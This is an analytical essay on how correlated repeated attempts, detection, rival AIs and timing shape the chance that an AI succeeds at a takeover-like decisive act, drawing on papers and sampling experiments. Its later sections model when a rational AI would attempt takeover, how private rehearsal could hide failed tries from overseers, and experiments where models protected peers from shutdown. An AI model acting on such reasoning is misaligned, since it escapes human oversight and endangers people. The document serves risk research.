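The average of *m* independent outcomes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the Kish number:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) rho)

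As *n* grows, the effective number of independent outcomes approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of any number of outcomes is no more precise than the average of ten independent ones.

The Kish number gives the wrong answer when used in the at-least-one formula. For a thousand attempts with a rho of 0.1, the Kish number is 9.9, and about ten independent attempts at 1% would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The actual chance in the beta example is 35%, which is equivalent to 43 independent attempts. The error grows with *n*, because the Kish number stays below ten however many attempts there are, while the equivalent number reaches 105 at a million attempts and keeps rising.

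The two numbers differ because they depend on different parts of the distribution of *p*. The precision of an average depends on the variance of *p*, and nearly nine-tenths of that variance comes from the 6% chance that *p* is above 5%. But a hundred attempts are almost certain to produce at least one success whether *p* is 5% or 50%. The chance of at least one success depends mainly on how likely *p* is to be very small, which has little effect on the variance.

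In fact, the mean and the correlation do not determine the chance of at least one success. Two other distributions of *p* have the same mean of 1% and the same rho of 0.1:

- *All or nothing*: *p* is 10.9% with probability 9.2%, and otherwise zero. A thousand attempts have a 9.2% chance of at least one success.
- *Nearly fixed*: *p* is almost always 0.9%, but there is a 0.1% chance that every attempt succeeds. A thousand attempts have a 99.99% chance of at least one success.

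The Kish calculation gives a close estimate in the first case, where a shared obstacle causes all of the correlation, but fails completely in the second. A measured correlation between AI systems is therefore little help in estimating the chance of at least one success unless the source of the correlation is also known.

The Kish number is also misleading for the best of many draws. A thousand systems with abilities correlated at 0.9 have a Kish number of 1.1, but the expected ability of the best one equals that of the best of four independent systems.

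Fortuna and Bertalanič found a gap of this kind when they ran teams of up to 30 copies of each of 13 open models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34% with one copy to 54% with 30. Taking the most common answer gained almost nothing, because each model tended to settle on the same answer whether or not it was right. The Kish number is a reasonable guide for a team that has to vote, but a decisive act needs no vote, since one copy's success takes effect whether or not the other copies would have agreed with it.

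The Kish ceiling also assumes that rho stays the same as the population grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna consider the case where rho instead shrinks as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1. The Kish number then grows roughly as *n*<sup>β</sup>, without limit. Adding models from different developers might give reason to expect such a fall in rho, but adding copies of one model does not.

In the beta example, suppose instead that the thousand attempts are split evenly among ten models, each with its own *p* drawn independently from the same beta distribution. One model fails all hundred of its attempts with probability 79%, so all ten models do so with probability 10%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 90%, compared with 35% if one model makes all thousand attempts. Real models from different developers presumably fall between these two cases, since they share some but not all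 of their weaknesses.

### Why successes come in clusters

Correlation leaves the expected number of successes unchanged. A thousand attempts with a mean *p* of 1% produce ten successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if there is a 65% chance of no successes, the other 35% of cases must average about 29.

The number of successes therefore varies much more in the beta example, with a standard deviation of about 32, compared with about 3 for independent attempts. The chance of fifty or more successes is about 6% in the beta example, but practically zero if the attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success.

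Lenders have long faced this problem, because a recession can make many borrowers default together. Palaisti works through an invented portfolio of 100 loans under two forecasts. Each loan has a 2% chance of default and the correlation is 0.10 in the first forecast, while the chance is 2.5% and the correlation is 0.40 in the second. The expected number of defaults rises from 2 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one default falls from 73% to 49%. The chance that all 100 borrowers default is tiny in both forecasts, but about 10¹⁹ times larger in the second.

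Palaisti's correlations are between the hidden scores that determine who defaults, not between the defaults themselves, so they are not directly comparable with the rho of 0.1 in the beta example. At a default rate of 2.5%, a correlation of 0.40 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between defaults.

The effect of clustering depends on the type of harm. When one success is enough to cause the full catastrophe, further successes add no harm, so concentrating the same expected number of successes in fewer cases makes a catastrophe less likely. When the damage from each success adds up, as it can with thefts or sabotage, clustering leaves the expected damage unchanged but makes the worst outcomes more likely.

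The comparison also holds the mean *p* fixed, but a real change might alter it. If everyone replaced a variety of models with copies of the most capable one, correlation would rise, but the average chance of success might rise too. The chance of at least one success could then rise or fall.

### What failures reveal about later attempts

If *p* is known and attempts are independent, a run of failures gives no information about the next attempt. If *p* is shared but unknown, each failure should lower an observer's estimate of *p*, though *p* itself doesn't change.

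In the beta example, the expected *p* after *j* failures is 0.09/(9 + *j*). It falls from 1% to 0.5% after nine failures, to about 0.08% after 100, and to about 0.009% after 1,000, so each early failure lowers it more than each later one.

A low expected *p* can still leave a substantial risk. After 100 failures, another thousand attempts have a 19% chance of at least one success, down from 35% for the first thousand. Treating the attempts as independent, each with the new expected value of 0.08%, would give 56%. That is about three times too high, because the remaining uncertainty about *p* makes the attempts correlated. After 1,000 failures, the next thousand attempts have a 6% chance of at least one success. The chance is about the same for another 10,000 attempts after 10,000 failures, and in this example it stays about the same whenever a long run of failures is followed by an equal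 number of new attempts.

The three cases start with the same mean and correlation, but how reassuring failures are depends heavily on which distribution is assumed beforehand. In the all-or-nothing case, 100 failures almost prove that success is impossible, since a *p* of 10.9% would produce such a run only about once in 100,000 times. The chance of at least one success in the next thousand attempts falls to about one in a million. In the nearly fixed case, the same 100 failures rule out only the remote possibility that every attempt succeeds, so the next thousand attempts still have a 99.99% chance of at least one success.

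For ordinary tasks, researchers can estimate the starting distribution from data. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* fits *a* and *b* to each language model's results on 57 mathematics problems, then updates the estimate for each problem from its number of successful attempts. Nobody has a comparable set of decisive acts with known outcomes. A forecaster could use results on smaller acts, such as escaping from a test environment, but would have to assume that the chances of success at decisive acts are distributed similarly.

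The update also applies only to attempts that share the same *p*. A hundred failures by one model are much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, or about the same model with better tools or weaker security around it. If the attempts failed because of a single obstacle, such as a password no copy could obtain, a leak of that password would make most of the record irrelevant.

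## Models in which failures are noticed and other AIs resist

The calculations so far assume that every attempt takes place, whatever happened in earlier ones. In practice, people might notice a failed attempt and withdraw the model or fix the weakness it used. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that each failure has probability *d* of ending the series. Let *T* be the probability that the series ever produces a success.

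The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails without ending the series, which leaves everything as it was at the start, so the chance of an eventual success is still *T*. This gives:

*T* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*T*

Solving for *T*:

*T* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table uses a *p* of one in a thousand.

| Chance that a failure ends the series (*d*) | At most 100 attempts | At most 1,000 attempts | No limit on attempts | Average number of attempts, no limit |
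|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 500 |
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | 100% | 1,000 |

If the chance *d* that a failure ends the series is 10%, the total chance of success is about 1%, however many attempts were possible. If *d* is 1%, the total is about 9%. The total is always *p* multiplied by the average number of attempts that take place, and that average is only 91 when *d* is 1%.

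Precautions remain effective however many attempts are possible, unlike in the basic calculation. When *d* is much larger than *p*, the total risk is close to *p*/*d*, so halving *p* or doubling *d* roughly halves it.

People's response to failures can also be partial. If each failure taught them enough to make the next attempt 1% less likely to succeed than the last (0.1%, then 0.099%, and so on), an endless series of attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success.

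The result depends on the ratio of *p* to *d*, and nobody knows *d* for a decisive act. This uncertainty raises the risk. People may have no way of seeing such failures, so suppose *d* is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but a thousand attempts now have a 34% chance of producing a success, compared with 9.1% if *d* is known to be 1%. Nearly all of the 34% comes from the case where *d* is zero.

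In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith writes that people may well notice and stop an AI that seeks power in unintended ways, but that this is not guaranteed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time.

Copies of one model are in one respect easier to stop than different models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares withdrawing a misbehaving model to a car manufacturer's recall, which deals with every copy at once. It adds that a model that had hidden its aims might by then have copied itself elsewhere and compromised other systems, and a recall would not reach those copies. With different models, a recall may end only one model's series of attempts. If ten models each have a *p* of 0.1% and a *d* of 1%, and a failure by one has no effect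 on the other nine, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. If any failure stopped all ten, the chance would be 9.1%.

### Attempts launched at the same moment

No response can interrupt attempts already under way. A thousand independent attempts made simultaneously still have a 63% chance of at least one success even if people notice every failure, because all the attempts have finished by the time anyone notices.

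Most real cases would fall between simultaneous attempts and a strict sequence, because responses take time. Suppose *d* is 10%, but another 500 attempts begin after a failure alerts people and before their response takes effect. The total chance of success is then about 40%, compared with 1% for an instant response. Better detection would barely help, because even if people noticed the first failure, the 500 attempts would still have a 39% chance of producing a success. The chance of success therefore depends mainly on how many attempts can start before people act, which depends on the speed of the response and on whether something prompts many instances to act together.

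### When other AIs try to stop the attempt

Other AIs could respond much faster than people. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a world with many superhuman AIs, each acting for different people, created in the hope that if one gets out of control, the others will shut it down. Each of the *n* AIs has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some chance of turning against human interests. An AI that turns escapes if its capability at least matches the combined capability of the others. The post calls such an escape a catastrophe and works through four rules for combining the others' capabilities.

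**Only the strongest counts.** In this model, the other AIs can resist only as well as the strongest among them, so only the strongest AI overall can escape. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the chance that this AI turns. If every AI has a 5% chance of turning, the risk is 5% however many AIs there are. If more capable AIs are more likely to turn, adding AIs increases the risk, because the strongest AI in a larger group tends to be more capable. Suppose that ability is normally distributed and that the chance of turning is 1% at average ability and doubles with each standard deviation. The strongest of ten AIs would then have about a 3% chance of turning, and the strongest of a thousand about a 10% chance.

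**Strengths add up.** If the others cooperate perfectly, the strongest AI escapes only if it matches all of them combined. The probability of this depends on how capabilities are distributed. If they are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, it is 1/(*n* − 1)! for *n* AIs, which is one in 24 for five AIs and about one in 360,000 for ten. If the strongest AI has a 5% chance of turning, the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% with five AIs and about one in seven million with ten. If the distribution has a long tail, the same safety requires far more AIs, because one AI may be stronger than hundreds of others combined.

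**Cooperation may be imperfect.** In the third case, the capability of a group of *M* AIs is the sum of its members' capabilities divided by *M*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* measures how inefficiently they work together. The AIs form the most capable group they can. They cooperate perfectly if *c* is 0 and gain nothing from cooperating if it is 1 or more. To match an AI ten times as capable as each of them, equally capable AIs would need a group of 10 if *c* is 0, 100 if it is 0.5 and ten billion if it is 0.9.

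The last case accounts for a difference in difficulty between escaping and catching by multiplying the group's strength by a factor *a*. If *a* is below 1, escaping is easier than catching, and AIs other than the strongest may also get away. If *a* is above 1, even the strongest may be unable to escape. The author thinks escape is probably easier, since an AI can conceal its intentions until the best moment, and uses a middle value of about 0.37 for *a*. With that value and a *c* of 0.5, it would take eight AIs to stop one of equal capability.

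The post then simulates the last case, assuming that the chance of turning averages 5%, that *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that capability is lognormal because improvements compound. The author guessed these inputs and invites readers to substitute their own.

In the first simulation, capabilities are fairly close together, and the best of 200 AIs would typically be about 16 times as capable as the median one. The chance of catastrophe is at most 15% in 95% of the simulated cases with ten AIs, and at most 1% in 95% of those with 200. In the second simulation, capabilities are widely spread, and the best of 200 AIs would typically be nearly 6,000 times as capable as the median one. Risks above 10% then remain quite likely even with 200 AIs.

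The result for ten AIs is not very encouraging, because a single AI with nothing to stop it would have almost the same bound. The author's distribution for the chance of turning has 95% of its weight below 14.6%. Having ten AIs may lower the risk in typical cases but does little to lower it in the worst ones.

The two simulations give different results because capabilities are more spread out in the second. The second also has a higher average, but this doesn't matter, because multiplying every AI's capability by the same number leaves the outcome of each contest unchanged. For the same reason, the post's assumption that capabilities are independent is pessimistic. If the logarithms of capability in the second simulation had a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of their variance would come from differences between AIs, and the results would match those of the first. In the extreme case, the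 AIs are copies of one model and equally capable. But because they are so alike, they could also go rogue together, leaving few or none to resist.

The model leaves out the possibility that errant AIs might cooperate to avoid capture, which the author acknowledges. With 200 AIs and a 5% chance of each turning, ten would turn on average, yet the model counts even these among the AIs trying to stop each other. In a summary posted as *Redundant AI alignment*, the author concludes that redundancy would probably help at first, become less effective over time and, under some assumptions, be counterproductive. In a reply to a comment, the author limits the model to cases where people have mostly solved alignment but can no longer supervise the AIs well themselves.

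Some evidence suggests that AIs may not resist one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, a tendency the researchers call "peer preservation". A later Fortune article (2026) says the researchers tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on a task that would lead to a peer's shutdown. A model that protects a peer from shutdown might still resist that peer's takeover attempt, but an AI that inflates a peer's performance review would be a poor monitor.

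### Whether to act now or wait

The models above take the number of attempts as given, while others predict when an AI that pursued its goals rationally would make one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives one unit of reward for each step it keeps running, and that people may shut down at any step. The AI can instead take over, which brings a one-time loss but permanently removes the risk of shutdown. It values each future step slightly less than the one before.

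If an AI values each step at 99% of the previous one and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, continuing under human control is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover, so it does better by taking over if it would lose less than about 49 units. An AI that valued each step at half the previous one wouldn't take over even if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown per step.

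In this model the AI either acts at once or never does, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that waiting brings no advantage. Suppose instead that a takeover has no downside in itself but can fail, and that failure means shutdown. The far-sighted AI in the example then needs at least a 51% chance of success. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per step, it needs only about 9%, and if shutdown at the next step is certain, about 1%. An AI reasoning in this way would rarely attempt a takeover with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, although it might if it cared even more about the distant future. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* starts from a similar condition, counting an AI as trying to take over only if it sees some realistic chance of success.

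By the same arithmetic, strict responses have a drawback. If people react to one failed attempt by shutting down AIs more readily, they may prevent further attempts, but they also give any remaining misaligned AI a reason to make an attempt even at worse odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates that people may try to shut it down.

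Suppose instead that an AI's chance of success grows by some factor each year it waits, because it gains resources. Each year it also risks losing its opportunity, because developers may replace it or a rival may overtake it. Waiting another year raises its overall chance of success if the growth factor multiplied by the chance of keeping the opportunity that year is more than 1.

- *Fast growth*: The AI's chance starts at 1% and doubles each year, and the yearly risk of losing the opportunity is 30%. Each year of waiting multiplies its prospects by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. It does best to wait seven years, until success is certain, even though it has only an 8% chance of lasting that long.
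- *Slow growth*: The chance rises by only 30% a year. Each year of waiting now multiplies the AI's prospects by 0.91, so it does best to act at once with a 1% chance. It would still do best to act at once if its chance were one in a million, provided that a failed attempt left it no worse off than losing the opportunity by waiting.

With slow growth, observers would see a hundred different models make a run of feeble attempts. If each failure had a 10% chance of ending the series, the total chance of a success would be about 9%. If the hundred models grew fast instead, observers would see no failures for seven years, and at least one model would almost certainly last long enough to succeed, provided their fates were independent. The outcome depends mainly on the growth rate compared with the yearly risk. The assumption that an AI's chance can keep doubling undetected is a strong one, since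 people's defences might improve too.

*Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum post, argues that waiting may be riskier for an AI than people usually suppose. Further training might change the AI's goal, which is as bad as defeat by the standards of its present goal, and developers might abandon the model for unrelated reasons. The post proposes that an AI would weigh this "goal decay" against how fast its chances of success improve. If goals decay quickly, the first attempts would come from earlier and less capable AIs than people expect. An AI would have little reason to hurry if it could protect its goal during training, or if its later goals would be close enough to its present one.

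*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) separates two risks that this argument treats as one. It models a country that has found a weakness in a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. "Stealth" is the probability that the weakness will still be usable next year if the country uses it now, and "persistence" is the same probability if the country waits. In the paper's example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the country discounts the following year by 10%, and using the weakness halves the chance that it will still be usable next year. The best policy is to use the weakness immediately, whatever the stakes, if persistence is 10%, but to wait for stakes of at least 4 if persistence is 100%.

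Higher stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence fixed at 80%, the best policy is to wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 10%, but to act at any stakes if stealth is also 80%. Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, but it was hidden well enough to escape detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

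Applied to AI, the model suggests that better detection of attempts favours waiting for a better opportunity, because it lowers stealth. People would then see fewer failures, and the attempts that did occur would be more likely to succeed. Replacing models frequently has the opposite effect, because it lowers persistence and so favours acting early. The analogy is loose, because a country can benefit repeatedly from the same weakness, whereas a decisive act needs to succeed only once.

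### How rivals change the number of attempts

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper, ask whether the first very powerful AI would disable all later ones. In their basic model it succeeds against a rival if:

Time to prepare an attack < rival's lag + time to prepare a defence

Suppose the first AI needs about 30 days to prepare an attack and its rival needs 3 to prepare a defence. If the rival is 15 days behind, the first AI has only about a 0.3% chance of winning, given the modest uncertainty the paper assumes about each figure. If the attack instead takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the first AI is almost certain to win. The rival's lag is decisive in both examples, and it tends to shrink as more developers compete.

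With several rivals, the first AI has to beat every one of them in time. If it had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals and the contests were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of beating them all. It may also not know whether it is first. Both facts favour defending over attacking, so extra rivals could reduce the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success. But if a failed attack left an AI no worse off than not attacking, it would attack however small its chance of winning.

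Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs don't bargain with each other, and they think other models of conflict would better suit a contest between AIs and people. Disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than the computer attacks they had in mind. They also warn that more AI developers would make it harder to detect and disable every dangerous system. Rivalry could therefore lower both *p* and *d*, and under the stopping formula, this has no benefit if they fall in the same proportion.

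The number of failures people would see before a serious attempt also depends on how well early AIs judge their odds. *Scheming AIs* (2023) expects that systems only somewhat more capable than people would find it hard to verify that the right moment had come, especially under constant testing and oversight. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects some systems to break out early and others to wait, whether or not that is rational. Another expects reckless attempts from weak systems, but fairly rational behaviour from any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity. A third doubts that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would usually choose takeover, since it could trade or negotiate instead.

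If the second commenter is right, people would probably see several failed attempts before facing a capable one. *Scheming AIs* predicts that catching real attempts would help both research and advocacy. But the early failures would come from weaker models, so they would reduce the later danger only if people responded by restraining the stronger models too.

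## Experiments in which one model tries the same task many times

Researchers can measure how much extra attempts help in practice by running one model on the same tasks many times. They usually report coverage, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. Two models with the same single-attempt score can have very different coverage. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has 50% coverage however often it tries. A model with an even chance of solving each task also scores 50% on one attempt, but its coverage rises to 99.9% after ten.

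### Up to 10,000 attempts at each task

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of tasks. GSM8K and MATH consist of mathematics word problems. The third set requires proofs that a computer can check, and the fourth, CodeContests, contains problems from programming competitions. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, contains real problems reported in open-source software, which a model has to fix by editing the code so that the project's tests pass.

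On the first four sets, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt started over from the same prompt, so the attempts differed only because the models choose their words partly at random. An attempt at SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of reading and editing files, so to save money the researchers limited the model they used there, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to 250 attempts per issue.

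The share of issues that the DeepSeek model solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Extra attempts could also cost less than using a more capable model. With the same tools, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

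But no model in the Pythia family solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect these models had seen little code in training. Success may still have been possible, since 10,000 failures on a problem are compatible with a *p* of up to about 0.03%.

Models from 2026 are much stronger, but their results still vary from one attempt to the next. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 tasks based on business workflows. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once, at 93.9%, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks every time, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3% of tasks on an average attempt and 46.9% every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for an agent built on GPT-5, which completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts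 but only about 36% all ten times.

A company that wants to automate its paperwork cares about the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt. For a decisive act, the share solved at least once matters instead, and the most reliable model may not score highest on that measure.

### What 250 attempts were worth

If every attempt on SWE-bench Lite had been an independent draw with a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues and 250 would have solved practically all of them. The 250 actual attempts solved 56%. Solving 1 − 0.841<sup>*m*</sup> = 0.56 for *m*, the equivalent number of independent attempts, gives about 4.7. The first five attempts were equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, so the other 245 added only 2.7.

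The same calculation for other results gives:

| Tasks and model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Coverage | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | 4.7 |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | about 310 |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | roughly 370 |
| GSM8K, average of 13 open models | 30 | 34.3% | 54.4% | 1.9 |

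The last row comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič, the others from Brown and colleagues.

These figures describe a task chosen at random. The attempts at a particular task were still independent, and the correlation comes only from not knowing how hard the task is, as with any shared but unknown *p*.

The issues the model could not solve do not by themselves explain the slow rise. Suppose that 44% of the issues were impossible for the model and that each attempt had a 28% chance of solving each of the others. Five attempts would then have solved 45% of the issues, and 15 would have solved almost 56%. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%, so the solvable issues must have differed a good deal in difficulty. Some of the 44% may also have been very hard rather than impossible.

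Levi shows that similar curves can arise if the attempts themselves are correlated, so that the *i*-th attempt is worth only *i*<sup>−κ</sup> of a fresh one. If κ is 1, the 250th attempt is worth 1/250 of a fresh attempt, and all 250 together are worth 6.1. Levi offers this as a description of the curve rather than a mechanism. In these experiments each attempt started afresh, so differences between tasks are the better explanation. The distinction matters because if attempts at one task did lose value in this way, thousands of them could fail even on a task with a respectable *p*.

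### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power law in the number of attempts. When coverage is high, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the unsolved share by about the same factor. This seems odd at first, because the chance that independent attempts all fail should shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

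Schaeffer and colleagues explain the puzzle in three steps, using the Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems and results from attempts to make models break their safety rules.

1. *On each task, failure falls exponentially.* With a *p* of 10%, the chance that every attempt fails halves with every 7 or so further attempts. With a *p* of 0.1%, it halves with every 693.
2. *The easy tasks drop out first.* After *k* attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose *p* is well above 1/*k*. Nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks whose *p* is around 1/*k* or lower.
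3. *The supply of hard tasks sets the pace.* If the number of tasks shrinks by a constant factor each time *p* becomes ten times smaller, the unsolved share shrinks by that factor with each tenfold increase in attempts.

For example, suppose that *p* is 10% on half of the tasks, 1% on a quarter, 0.1% on an eighth, and so on. The unsolved share is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, which is a power law, even though the unsolved share within each group falls exponentially. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all the unsolved tasks have a *p* of 0.1% or less, though such tasks made up only a quarter of the original set.

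Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the tasks one by one and found the exponential fall they expected. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because of how coverage at *k* is usually estimated. The standard method is to make more than *k* attempts and calculate how often *k* of them, picked at random, would include a success. With thousands of attempts, this produces a nearly exponential curve for a single task almost automatically. The stronger evidence is that the measured values of *p* were concentrated near zero in the way the explanation requires.

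One exception also supports this explanation. In the second set of results, Llama 3 8B was jailbroken on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. No prompt had an extremely low success rate, so the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. A slow rise in coverage therefore depends on the set containing enough tasks that are nearly impossible for the model, and isn't a general law about language models.

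The same reasoning allows researchers to forecast coverage from fewer attempts. They can estimate the distribution of *p* across the tasks and calculate the coverage curve from that, rather than extending the curve directly. In tests on artificial data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. But after a thousand attempts at a task, a researcher cannot distinguish a *p* of one in a hundred thousand from a *p* of one in a billion. The method counts the tasks with no successes and relies on the fitted distribution to estimate how their values of *p* are spread over that range, which is where a forecast about a decisive act would most need data.

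### Recognising the successful attempt

Coverage is useful only if a person or program can pick out the successful attempt. Proof checkers and software tests do this automatically for some tasks. For word problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a combination of the two. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of the best of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

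Voting fails here because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common. More randomness doesn't help voting either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made one model's word choice more random, its answers became less correlated and its coverage with 30 attempts rose, but voting accuracy stayed the same because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

When successes are rare, identifying them also requires an exceptionally accurate checker. Suppose *p* is 0.1% and a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the attempts it accepts will be correct. Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution, although removing those issues left the results much the same. On CodeContests, the tests for 35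 of the 122 problems they examined rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

Trained checkers can close part of the gap. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used a small model called Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent. The chosen attempts succeeded on 90.2% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 78.0% of tasks in a set of software issues. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% and 75.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, chose less well than Scout from the same candidates, so skill at checking doesn't simply follow from general ability.

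Open-ended tasks, such as writing, may have no correct answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared ways of combining several models' answers on 42 tasks. It scored each method by how often judges preferred its output to that of a single strong model, so 0.5 means no improvement. Having judges pick the best answer from a team of different models scored 0.81, while blending all the answers into one scored 0.18. The first figure is probably too high, since the effects shrank by 53–67% when other judges did the scoring.

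The paper also derives how good the selection has to be for a mixed team to be worthwhile. Suppose the strongest model averages 65 points alone, while a mixed team's answers average 50 and its best answer averages 80. The selector then has to capture at least half of the 30-point gap between the team's average and its best answer. When the team was made up of copies of a single model, independent judges rated the copies' answers as ties in all 756 comparisons, which left the selector no basis for choosing among them. The ties could mean that the answers were equally good or that the judges could not see the differences.

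### When the world does the checking

A decisive act needs no vote or judge to pick out the successful attempt, so in that respect coverage is a better guide to the danger than voting results or single-attempt scores.

However, an AI outside an experiment may not get a second try. In coverage experiments, every attempt starts from the same clean state, and nobody changes the task because an earlier attempt failed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that many actions by AI agents are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a record, sending a message or making a payment. An irreversible early step can also limit what the agent can do later in the same attempt. Coverage after 250 attempts therefore describes 250 separate attempts made in parallel or with a full reset before each one, not a single AI trying 250 times in the real world.

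An AI with a private checker could avoid part of this problem by rehearsing. Suppose an act has two stages, one with a 1% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. A single attempt at both succeeds one time in a thousand. If the AI can practise the first stage offline, with a checker that shows when it has found a solution, 500 tries give it a 99% chance of finding one. It can then make one real attempt with a *p* of about 10%. People would see only that attempt, and they would get no warning from the failed practice tries unless they were monitoring the AI's private work.

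How far this could go depends on which stages an AI can rehearse. It can test a program on its own copy of the software, but it has no comparable way to test how a government or a rival AI would respond.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

An AI can search for software flaws entirely in private. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found one flaw that the team considered the most critical, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the most critical flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

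Several features of the procedure made repeated attempts more useful. Each run took place in a container cut off from the internet, so a failure cost only money. The model first rated every file in the project by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and the team started with the highest-rated files. Each run concentrated on a different file, which made the runs less likely to find the same flaw. The team looked mainly for a type of flaw that a standard tool can confirm automatically and very reliably. A final instance of the model filtered out findings that were genuine but unimportant.

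The runs searched different places, so we can't conclude that *p* was one in a thousand. Most runs may have had no chance of finding the flaw because it wasn't in the file they examined. Repeated runs on the right file might have found it nearly every time or hardly ever. If they would have found it nearly every time, the search depended more on covering many files than on luck, and most of a thousand runs on the same file would have been wasted.

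The search still bears on the argument from many attempts, because the person paying for it doesn't need to know which case applies. At an average of under $20 per run, they can afford a thousand runs to get one that succeeds. Defenders can do this as well as attackers, and these searchers wanted the flaws fixed. Finding a flaw is also very different from a decisive act, since it is the kind of stage an AI could rehearse.

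### What reinforcement learning does to coverage

Developers now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checker. The model makes several attempts at a task, the checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This raises the model's success rate on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also expands the range of tasks the model can solve when given many attempts.

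*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the "base" models, which hadn't had this training, overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

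There are two explanations for why training might narrow coverage. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes it to the small number of attempts that training uses. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem on which its *p* is 1%, there is an 85% chance that none succeeds, which leaves training no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and can wipe out the rare solution. In Zhou's tests, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems improved both the single-attempt rate and coverage.

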